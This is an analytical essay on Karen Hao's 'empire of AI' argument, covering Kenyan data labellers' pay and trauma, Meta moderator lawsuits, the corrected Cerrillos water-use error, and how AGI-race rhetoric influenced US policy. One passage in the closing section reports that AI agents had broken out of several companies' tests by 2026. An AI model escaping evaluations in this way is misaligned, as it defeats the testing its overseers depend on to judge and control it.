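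- They control knowledge. Before ChatGPT, Hao says, companies attracted researchers by promising that they could publish their work. OpenAI then argued that open research could help "bad actors", and its competitors became secretive too. Most AI researchers work for these companies, so outsiders learn mainly what the companies want them to learn.
- They claim a mission. Empires said they were bringing civilisation, and AI companies say they are bringing AGI.

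The promise of AGI is central to Hao's argument because the companies use it to justify their practices. She calls AGI a rhetorical tool. She says Altman describes it to Congress as a way to cure cancer and solve climate change, to chief executives as an employee they can buy, and to consumers as a friend or assistant.

Describing AGI differently to different audiences doesn't prove bad faith. A vaccine maker may talk to ministers about lives saved and to hospital managers about costs, and be right both times. Hao's evidence would be stronger if the promises contradicted one another, for example if Altman told workers that AGI wouldn't replace them and told their employers that it would. She doesn't think AI executives and researchers are simply lying, though. She had expected their beliefs to differ from what they said, but she met people who had joined for the salary and later came to believe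 in AGI without question.

Hao particularly objects to scale. She says companies have no scientific reason to train ever larger models, and she would prefer small systems for single tasks, such as forecasting the weather or fitting renewable energy into the grid. Her claim about scientific reasons goes too far. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published measurements showing that language models predicted text steadily better as model size, data and computing power increased. The companies therefore had a scientific reason to expect more from larger models, though the measurements gave them no reason to think that other people should bear the burdens.

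### What Sama's workers did and earned

Much of the evidence on wages comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine article based on four interviews and hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips.

OpenAI needed the work because GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was trained on text from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. The training data ran to hundreds of billions of words, too many for people to clean by hand, so the company built a second AI system to detect abuse. Workers labelled passages that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, and the system learned from these examples to recognise similar text. OpenAI then built the detector into ChatGPT to catch abusive answers before users saw them.

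Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya, Uganda and India, did the labelling between November 2021 and March 2022. About three dozen of its Kenyan employees worked on the project. They said they had to label 150 to 250 passages, some more than 1,000 words long, in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70 passages per shift.

| | Dollars per hour |
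|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | 12.50 |
| Junior labellers' take-home pay, according to Perrigo | 1.32 to 1.44 |
| Senior labellers' take-home pay, according to Perrigo | up to 2.00 |
| Take-home pay, according to Sama | 1.46 to 3.74 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | 1.52 |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of labelling, and a junior labeller took home about a ninth of that. Sama said the rate also had to cover offices, benefits and team leaders. Without Sama's accounts, outsiders can't tell how much was profit.

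The comparison with the receptionist is slightly unfair to Sama, because the minimum wage is a pre-tax figure and the labellers' pay is given after tax. Still, Sama paid people who read descriptions of child abuse roughly the legal minimum for a receptionist. Their pay included a basic salary of about $170 a month and a monthly bonus of about $70 for the explicit content.

OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay the labellers more. It said the contracts were worth about $150,000, which pays for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Paying the labellers another $2 an hour would have cost $24,000. About a year later, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion. OpenAI said Sama had been responsible for pay and counselling.

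Naftali Wambalo has a degree in mathematics and taught AI systems to identify people and objects. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*, he told the American programme 60 Minutes that a company should not pay less than people need just because Kenya is poor. The programme reported that workers earned $2 an hour before tax, close to Perrigo's figures.

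All four labellers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Interviews with four people who agreed to speak to a reporter can't show how common such injuries were. But nobody disputes that the passages described murder, torture and the abuse of children, and a careful employer would have expected some harm.

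Sama ended the work eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked it, in a separate project, to collect images in categories that included illegal ones. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. Employees said their managers had also blamed a recent TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. When Sama told the labellers that it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, they replied that the work had been a way to provide for their families. Most moved to other projects and lost the monthly bonus, and some lost their jobs.

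### Sama after OpenAI

Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, first gave Sama 0 out of 10 in 2023, then raised the score to 5 after Sama promised 24 changes. In its second audit, in 2025, it lowered the score to 3, partly because it couldn't confirm seven of those changes (Fairwork, 2025).

The 2025 audit found that Sama paid on time and above the legal minimum. Its lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, nearly twice the legal minimum at the time for a general labourer in Nairobi but still below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama had left workers' dependents out of its calculation of food costs.

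Job insecurity was a bigger problem. Sama gave no permanent contracts, even after several years of service, and between contracts it could "bench" workers, who waited without pay in the hope of being rehired. Workers said fear of being benched kept them quiet and made them work longer hours. One said that when workers asked for higher pay or shorter hours, management replied, "You have a choice; you can quit."

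Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers. It recruited them through unions, other organisations and social media, because Sama refused access to its offices and wouldn't allow a survey of all staff. People with complaints were probably more likely to come forward, so the interviews can't show how many employees were afraid. This problem doesn't affect the finding on permanent contracts. The audit led to improvements, such as pay for compulsory meetings.

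Sama has defended its record by saying that it offered four times the local minimum wage, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Four times the receptionist's minimum wage would have been $6.08 an hour, but Sama itself said that no one on the OpenAI project could earn more than $3.74. The company may have been using a lower minimum, since Kenya sets different ones for different jobs and places, or referring to better-paid staff.

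### Lawsuits and unions

The best-known lawsuits concern work that Sama did for Meta, the owner of Facebook, until March 2023. Sama's moderators in Nairobi watched videos of killings and child abuse to decide what to remove. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022 and said that Sama had sacked him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued the following year, seeking $1.6 billion over their dismissal, their pay and the damage to their mental health.

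Meta argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it had no activities there and hadn't employed the moderators. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. But the judges refused to make the companies pay the moderators' salaries while the case continued.

Since then the case has moved slowly. The court had only ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination when allAfrica published *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* in April 2026, so the headline suggests a bigger victory than the moderators had won. In February the court had postponed its rulings, and Wambalo, one of the petitioners, told allAfrica that the delays were adding to their psychological harm. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) describes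 the accusations before the court in October, which included human trafficking and modern slavery and had yet to be proven. Another 30 moderators have sued separately for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

The workers have also organised. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT making shared demands. One had taught science at a university before he joined Sama. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the OpenAI project, appears on the website of Tech Worker Community Africa, one of several new groups of data workers.

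The Kenyan government wants more of these jobs. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in computer-based services, and Parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour abuses. Thirty-five workers challenged the bill in court. A different lawsuit concerns hate speech on Facebook during the war in Ethiopia. Gathimba (2026) discusses it in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* and argues that the government has effectively sided with Meta for the sake of outsourcing jobs. The government's role resembles that of the local middlemen through whom empires worked, except that Kenyans can vote their government out.

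The government has reason to worry about losing the work. In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama, which then announced layoffs of 1,108 people, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Two months earlier, Sama's workers had told journalists that they were seeing private footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing them. But the language of centre and periphery describes the case well, because a decision by an American company put more than a thousand Kenyans out of work and they had no say in it.

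### A colonial supply chain?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) presents Sama's work for OpenAI as part of a "colonial supply chain of AI". The chain starts in mines. Africa supplies 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics. Factories in East Asia refine the materials and assemble the hardware, workers in poorer countries label the data, and companies in the West keep the best-paid jobs and most of the profit.

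Following Quijano, they argue that the racial division of labour in Spain's American colonies outlived the empires and that AI companies now depend on it. In those colonies, wages and official posts went mainly to white people.

The gap between $12.50 and $1.32 fits this account, but the industry's geography fits it only partly. Muldoon and Wu note that many people who do short labelling tasks online live in the United States. They also place Taiwan and South Korea in the middle of the chain. Both were Japanese colonies until 1945, and their companies now make some of the most valuable chips in the world. A colonial past alone therefore can't explain why Kenya's position in the industry is so much weaker than Taiwan's.

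Muldoon and Wu compare the labellers' pay with the minimum wage but not with what they would have earned without Sama. Piotrowska reports that Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist based in South Africa, thinks such workers need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but also emphasises that their jobs provide income where there is little other work. De Vries sees the situation as neither pure exploitation nor pure benevolence.

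The two views are compatible, because a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. Suppose a woman could earn $1 an hour selling vegetables and takes $1.40 to label descriptions of abuse. She gains 40 cents an hour, and banning the job would make her poorer. But the client pays $12.50 an hour for the work, and she may have accepted the job before she knew what she would have to read. Defenders of the job compare her wage with what she could earn elsewhere, while critics compare it with what the client pays. More accurate figures would not show which comparison matters more.

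History affects how much blame the employer deserves. Kenya's colonial government seized farmland for European settlers and taxed African households in cash, partly to make Africans work on the settlers' farms. It created the need for wages that the settlers then exploited. Sama profited from its workers' lack of better options, as critics say, but it didn't make them poor and couldn't stop them from leaving, so the charge against it is weaker than the one against the colonial government.

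### The thousandfold error in Cerrillos

In 2019, when Chile was nine years into a severe drought, Google applied to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of the capital, Santiago. According to Hao's book, members of MOSACAT, a local group that campaigns on water, read all 347 pages of the application and found that Google planned to use 169 litres of drinking water per second to cool the centre's computers.

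Hao wanted to compare this with what the residents used. The local water company had answered a freedom-of-information request with a figure of 5,097,946 litres for 2019, so she calculated:

169 litres × 31,536,000 seconds in a year = 5,329,584,000 litres

5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 = 1,045

The book therefore said that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population of Cerrillos. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that this couldn't be right. If 88,000 people shared 5,097,946 litres a year, each would have about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing.

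The water company had written "litres" when it meant cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. With the correct unit, each resident used about 159 litres a day, a normal amount for Chile, and the ratio falls from 1,045 to 1.045.

Hao had doubted the figure before publication. Her Chilean collaborator asked the company whether it had confused the units but got no reply, and local journalists and organisations told them the numbers were right. Dividing the figure by the population would have been a better check than asking more people. After Masley's article, Hao investigated again, and on 17 December she published a correction in which she thanked him and took full responsibility (Hao 2025).

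According to WIRED, Masley runs an effective altruist organisation in Washington. Hao still changed her text, although a critic of the TESCREAL bundle might have dismissed him for that reason. His affiliation doesn't affect the result of the division. On this point, unlike Balfour, she was willing to change her mind because of evidence from an opponent.

### A permit is a maximum

Masley had another objection, which Hao didn't accept. The 169 litres per second was the most Google could draw, and a company applies for enough water to cover the hottest day of the year with every computer running. It also has an incentive to ask for too much at the start, because asking again later is harder.

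To estimate normal use, Masley looked at Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which were allowed to draw the same maximum amount as the Chilean centre. They used 275 million gallons in a year, about 20% of their limit, so he concluded that the Chilean centre would have used about 22% as much water as the people of Cerrillos.

However, his calculation contains three different annual totals. Twenty percent of the permit is about 1.07 billion litres a year. He rounds this up to a million gallons a day, which is 1.38 billion litres a year, but gives the annual total as 1.767 billion. The table compares all three totals with the permit, residents' water use in Cerrillos, and the water company's total sales across its service area of about 650,000 people.

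| Assumption | Billion litres a year | Compared with Cerrillos residents | Share of company's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full permit, all year | 5.33 | 1.045 times | 9.8% |
| The total in Masley's text | 1.77 | 0.35 times | 3.3% |
| A million gallons a day | 1.38 | 0.27 times | 2.6% |
| 20% of the permit | 1.07 | 0.21 times | 2.0% |

Masley's method therefore implies between a fifth and a third of residents' use, and even this range depends on a single comparison, with The Dalles, Oregon. He argues that The Dalles, if anything, needs more cooling than Cerrillos because its hottest month averages 88°F, against 71°F in Cerrillos. But he seems to be comparing afternoon temperatures in Oregon with a day-and-night average in Chile. January afternoons in Santiago reach about 86°F, so the two places need about the same cooling in summer. The comparison is still reasonable, but it doesn't have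 the safety margin he claimed.

Hao gives two reasons for keeping the maximum. Scientists don't agree on how much to subtract for a data centre that doesn't exist yet, so any reduction would be a guess. Companies can also ask for more water later. In the Spanish region of Aragon, Amazon applied to increase the authorised water use of its three data centres by 48%, citing hotter weather.

In her corrected sentence, Hao writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos" over a year. Google would have had to draw the maximum almost continuously to do that, including at night and through the winter. Masley's lower figures are more realistic for a whole year. The maximum is the right figure for judging whether the town would have enough water on a hot afternoon during a drought, so readers would benefit from seeing both.

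Hao's second correction concerns global water use. Her book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited, from the University of California, Riverside, gave those figures for withdrawal, meaning all the water taken from a source. Water counts as consumed only if it doesn't return, usually because it evaporates. The study estimated consumption at 100 to 158 billion gallons, about 9% of the withdrawal figure.

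The difference is so large because most of the withdrawal happens at the power stations that supply the data centres. A power station may take water from a river for cooling and return nearly all of it, somewhat warmer. The book now says that AI could "use" the larger amount and explains that this includes generating electricity. It also no longer implies that all of the water is fresh or drinkable.

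Google never built its planned data centre. It abandoned the design in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the local aquifer. Hao adds that after years of protest, the Chilean government set up a roundtable where residents and activists could discuss data centres with companies such as Google and Microsoft. The dispute over water continues because more than a dozen other data centres are operating or planned around Santiago.

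### What is left of the comparison

The corrections weaken Hao's argument about resources but do not affect her evidence on labour in Kenya. A data centre that used a fifth as much water as the town's residents would still be a big customer in a drought, but a water company can plan for an extra 2% or 3% of demand. The researchers WIRED consulted said the effect depends on location. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, saw no national crisis in the United States but expected serious problems where water was already scarce.

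Masley would describe the arrangement as a trade rather than an empire, with a country giving up some water and getting a new industry to tax. In the podcast interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), the two agree that AI should be compared with other industries. That is a good rule, but judging a trade requires knowing both what a place gives up and what it receives, and Masley estimates only what Cerrillos would have given up. He concedes that data centres employ few people, and tax paid to the national government might do little for the town.

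Hao also objects to secrecy about water use. When Google planned a data centre in Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to say how much water it would use, saying the information was proprietary. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued and won in March 2023. The data centre would have used two million gallons of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people. Google later switched to a waterless cooling system and cut the project to a third of its original size.

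Masley thinks Google would really have used about 0.3% of the water supplied by the system that serves Montevideo. If that's right, the ministry could have avoided the lawsuit by disclosing the figure. People can't agree to a trade when the government conceals what they are giving up. But such secrecy isn't limited to former colonies. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to hide how much water Google's data centres used, calling the figure a trade secret.

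Pena's victory and the court order in Chile also count against the analogy. Egyptians under British occupation had no court that could order the British to leave. Hao answers that empires always seem inevitable until people resist and they fall. But if a company's success shows that it is an empire, and its defeat shows that empires fall, no outcome in Cerrillos could have counted against her analogy. Like Couldry and Mejias, she could fix this by describing a powerful company that would not count as an empire. Such a company might, for instance, publish its water use before applying for a permit and accept a local refusal.

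Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone had perfect figures. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the resource use of computing, told WIRED that it comes down to "what is the value of the service being delivered". A burger takes more than 400 gallons of water to produce, and few people object, because they think burgers are worth it. Someone who considers chatbots useless will object to any water they use, however accurately it is measured.

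The promise of AGI makes this harder, because the service doesn't exist yet. Hao objects that AI companies use speculation about the future to justify harm to people today. Even if AGI were likely enough to cure diseases that the project was worthwhile for humanity as a whole, it would still be unclear why people in Cerrillos should give up water for it, or why people in Nairobi should read descriptions of torture for $1.32 an hour, when others will own the result.

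## The AGI race in United States policy

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the power of technology companies, went further than Hao and argued that the promise of AGI changes what the American government does. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If this is right, a story told by a few companies affects people in the United States and elsewhere who never agreed to it, through export rules, public spending and legislators' decisions not to pass laws.

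Many American officials have repeated the story of a race to AGI, but it is much harder to show that the story changed any of their decisions.

### How AGI wins an argument

AI Now describes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Companies say that AGI is close, and that if one of them doesn't build it, another will. People then start preparing for AGI and stop asking whether anyone should build it.
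2. Companies say AGI will solve the hardest problems, such as cancer and climate change. Almost any present cost looks small in comparison.
3. If China might get there first, delay looks dangerous as well as wasteful.
4. The government therefore helps the companies and puts off regulating the AI systems people already use.
5. Officials treat people who understand AI as experts on everything it might change. Nurses and teachers, who know the work itself, lose influence over how their employers use it.

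Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so the country should build more data centres and let AGI solve it. This could be a good argument, but it needs an estimate of how much AGI would cut emissions, how soon, and how likely AGI is to arrive, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify building any number of power stations to run data centres.

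AI Now says both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of the companies by encouraging investment, using executive powers and declining to regulate. It also blames fear of losing the race for increasingly strict controls on exports to China.

AI Now doubts that AGI is near. It cites a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. But the survey dates from early 2025, before the rapid gains on tests such as ARC-AGI-3, and it asked whether scaling would work rather than when AGI would arrive. AI Now's political argument doesn't depend on the survey, because a government can use a forecast as an excuse just as easily if the forecast is true.

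AI Now's historical example partly undermines its argument. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI in general, because it feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed, and AI Now fairly presents it as a warning about grand promises. But fear of a foreign rival and hope of new weapons were enough to secure its funding at a time when hardly anyone was talking about "AGI".

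Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, put the charge more strongly in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), describing claims about AGI as "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They say these claims helped motivate two decisions.

Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. President Trump announced it in January 2025 at a press conference where Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". AGI was part of the pitch, but the money was private, so Stargate is better evidence about investors than about government policy.

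The other is a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. Senators had heard the same promises about AGI as the House, so those promises do not override every other argument in Congress.

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, says in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the story leads governments to regulate imaginary future systems while neglecting warehouse workers whom software monitors today. His main American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models.

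AI Now and O'Sullivan agree that present harms get too little attention. But taking powerful AI seriously led the Biden administration to issue an order requiring companies to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration regarded the rule as a burden on the industry.

### A national project to build AGI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, published a 165-page essay that treats AGI as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argues as follows:

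1. The computing power used to train the largest models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms have roughly the same effect again. Together they amount to a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. In four years OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school student. Another jump of that size could produce AGI by 2027.
2. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could do AI research themselves and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
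3. Superintelligence would decide wars, so a lead of even a few months could matter.
4. China can build power stations faster than the United States, and American laboratories are so badly guarded that it could steal their methods or the finished models.
5. A start-up can't defend itself against Chinese spies, and no chief executive should command such a weapon. The American government will therefore take charge by 2027 or 2028.

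The conclusion depends on every step, so a reader who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 17%. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date. Most of the argument would still hold with a later date, but governments would have more time to find an alternative.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction about what the government will do, not a recommendation. Yet he also calls the government project the only sane option. Even if events confirm the prediction, readers who prefer an alternative could still reject the recommendation.

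His plan for other countries most concerns postcolonial critics. He wants an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, to stay well ahead of its rivals and use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once its victory was certain, the alliance would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on what they could build. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says ultimately rests on American military power.

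A short decolonial reply, by a European who describes his outlook as antimilitarist, draws on the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. Santos argues, much as Quijano does with his idea of the coloniality of knowledge, that Western institutions dominate partly by presenting their own knowledge as universal. The reply finds this pattern in Aschenbrenner's essay, which treats American security as the goal, gives most of humanity no part in the decision and ignores what a system built around American interests would mean for anyone else. Europe, too, could end up dependent on American technology and rules. The reply proposes making AGI a joint effort of many regions and cultures rather than giving it up.

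Aschenbrenner's essay centres on the United States, but that doesn't refute its argument. If a few months' lead could decide a war, people in Nairobi would have reason to care who had it. Aschenbrenner also says he doesn't know what the right values are, rather than simply assuming that American values are best. He says he trusts democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes.

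This defence works better inside the United States than outside it. Americans can vote out a president who enforces bad safety norms, but Kenyans can't. If one country sets the rules for everyone, people in other countries lack the means of correction that Aschenbrenner values in democracy.

The history of nuclear weapons shows how other countries might react. India refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to have them. Thirty years later Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". But a rule that favours the powerful can also protect people who had little say in writing it. Most former colonies signed the treaty, and African states later agreed among themselves to keep the continent free of nuclear weapons.

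### What happened to the plan

Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, recommended the essay online in September 2024. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites both the essay and the commission. It warns that if a national project used existing suppliers, China could hide sabotage in the project's data centres.

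Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted, in the month his essay was published, that he was an AI investor. He soon started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if companies and governments build what he says they must, so his advice needs support from people with no financial stake in it.

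By May 2026, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had held up much better than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a personal blog post comparing his essay with later events, found that most of the technical predictions it examined had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened its export controls. The data centres were also smaller than he had called for. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* calculated that Stargate's $100 billion a year was about a tenth of what he thought AGI would require.

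Some of his political deadlines run to 2028, so he may yet be right. But influential people read the essay and AI improved about as fast as he predicted, yet the government mostly did not act as he predicted. This counts against the view that belief in AGI dictates policy.

### The word "frontier"

Policymakers and companies usually call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier AI". In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an October 2023 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) relayed a question from Dan McQuillan, who wrote a book on resisting AI. He asked whether anyone had written a good critique of the settler-colonial outlook behind the term, and Hanna didn't know of one.

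At least two critiques of the term "frontier" in AI appeared in 2024. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* called for people to reject the term because of its colonial associations. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders compared AI development to the American frontier. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in 1893 that the settlers' movement west had shaped the American character. Later historians, including Patricia Nelson Limerick, showed how settlers had used the idea of a frontier to justify taking land from the people who lived there.

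Schneier and Sanders fear that the word "frontier" gives AI companies the kind of permission gold miners had in 1840s California, where the authorities let miners who trespassed on public land keep their claims and rights to the water. AI companies have trained models on copyrighted books and pictures before courts decided whether this was legal. The comparison fits well because western land looked free to settlers who ignored its owners, much as a library of pirated novels looks free to anyone who ignores the copyright holders.

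It is less clear that the word "frontier" itself does any harm. It doesn't always refer to the American West, since economists use it for the most that a given technology can produce. Nerlich (2023) searched a database of academic articles for "frontier AI" and found the earliest example in a 2019 article by Chinese authors about medicine. The innovation scholar Jack Stilgoe credits OpenAI with the term. But some people in AI policy chose it for its effect. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the view that "frontier" would be well received in Washington, and one person's worry about its link to American expansion and colonialism.

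California used the frontier metaphor in a law that regulates AI companies. Its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. The European Union's law, which calls similar models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", also imposes duties on their developers. If the metaphor encouraged lawmakers to leave companies alone, laws that use it should be weaker, but two laws are too few to settle the question.

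### From lobbying to decisions

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, is the most detailed account of how the race story reached Washington. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for think tanks and fellowships that appear in the account.

One of the earliest appeals to an AGI race with China failed. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI raised the money elsewhere, mostly from Microsoft.

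Better outcomes followed later pitches. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During those years the software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI lobbied for higher spending to counter China, and both won large contracts. The lobbying may not have caused these outcomes, since generals who worry about China already have a reason to buy such software.

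The same problem affects the larger decisions:

| Decision | Evidence of influence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China, October 2022 | People who worried about very powerful AI helped to design them | The government's stated reasons were Chinese weapons and surveillance |
| Veto of California's AI safety bill SB 1047, September 2024 | A campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill would help China | The governor's stated reasons concerned the design of the bill |
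| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | It contained measures that OpenAI had requested in the name of beating China | Trump had made American dominance in AI the official aim before OpenAI sent its requests |
| Order to promote AI exports, July 2025 | Nvidia and officials close to the industry wanted the world to use American technology | Exports earn money whether or not AGI arrives |

The best case that belief in AGI has influenced US policy is the limits on chip exports. In 2021 a national commission under Schmidt recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces much of the work on the 2022 rules to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who later advised the White House. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, senior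 officials worried more openly that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate for good. A believer in AGI therefore had the power to act on that belief and acted in line with it. But someone who had never heard of AGI could have supported the same rules to slow China's missile programme.

The idea of an AI race survived the change of government from Biden to Trump, although several of Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The advisers defined winning differently. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, thought the winner would be the country whose chips and software the world used. Biden's officials had wanted to withhold chips from China for fear of losing the race, but under Sacks's definition, selling China the same chips became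 a way to win.

This suggests that belief in AGI affected the details of chip policy, because the policy loosened when the belief weakened. But Nvidia, which makes the chips and had lobbied against the limits, also had more influence with the new administration, so the comparison can't separate the effect of officials' beliefs from the effect of Nvidia's influence.

The AI Action Plan shows how convenient the race had become as a justification for policy. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In its advice on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, from building data centres to letting companies train models on copyrighted work. The final plan promised measures that OpenAI wanted and the administration already favoured, such as faster approval for data centres and more government use of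 AI, but it did nothing about copyright. So Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was exaggerating when she told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The export order, Executive Order 14320, has the most direct effect on the Global South. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer other countries complete packages of American AI: chips, data systems, models, security and software for fields such as farming and medicine. The government can support these packages with loans and guarantees. The number of companies that apply measures demand for this help, but not belief in AGI.

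A health ministry in Ghana that bought such a package might have a working system much sooner than if it built its own, but it would find it hard to replace one part without the others or to refuse a price increase. Postcolonial critics have good reason to worry about this dependence, which resembles the old trade in finished goods between centre and periphery. But it has almost nothing to do with AGI, since a company selling tractors on the same terms would create the same problem.

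### The same belief as a reason to slow down

People who expect powerful AI soon have also given some of the strongest arguments for restraint. Even Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead over China partly so that it would have time to stop. He wrote that it could delay for six months to make a system safe if it led by two years, but would race if it led by two months. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful because each side could gain too much by cheating. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that he was too pessimistic about international cooperation and hadn't properly considered a pause. It compared his essay with earlier cases in which great powers failed to deal with a danger to all of humanity because they treated it as a matter of national security.

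Amodei has proposed different policies while holding the same belief. In 2024 he proposed that a group of democracies should develop AI quickly, deny their rivals advanced chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. He still expected very powerful AI, and his title still used the word "frontier". Employees of AI companies had already called for restraint in a letter that July.

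These appeals fit AI Now's argument that warnings about extinction have helped the industry by making its products look all-powerful. Warnings can have that effect, but one that costs a company money is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators before its competitors did, but a binding limit on its most profitable models would be stronger evidence that its warnings are more than advertising.

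The American government accepted much less than Amodei had asked for. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The administration signed it even though its adviser had earlier called imminent AGI a distraction. But at about the same time, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

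Belief in AGI raises the stakes of a policy decision but doesn't determine what the decision should be. Suppose two officials in Washington both think that AGI is near, that a rushed project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and a careful one a 2% chance, and that a Chinese victory would be half as bad as the disaster. One believes that going slowly would raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 30 percentage points. She considers that as bad as a 15-point increase in the risk of disaster, which is more than the 8 points that caution would remove, so she favours the race. The other thinks the chance of a Chinese victory would rise by only 10 points, equivalent to 5 points of disaster risk, so he favours slowing down.

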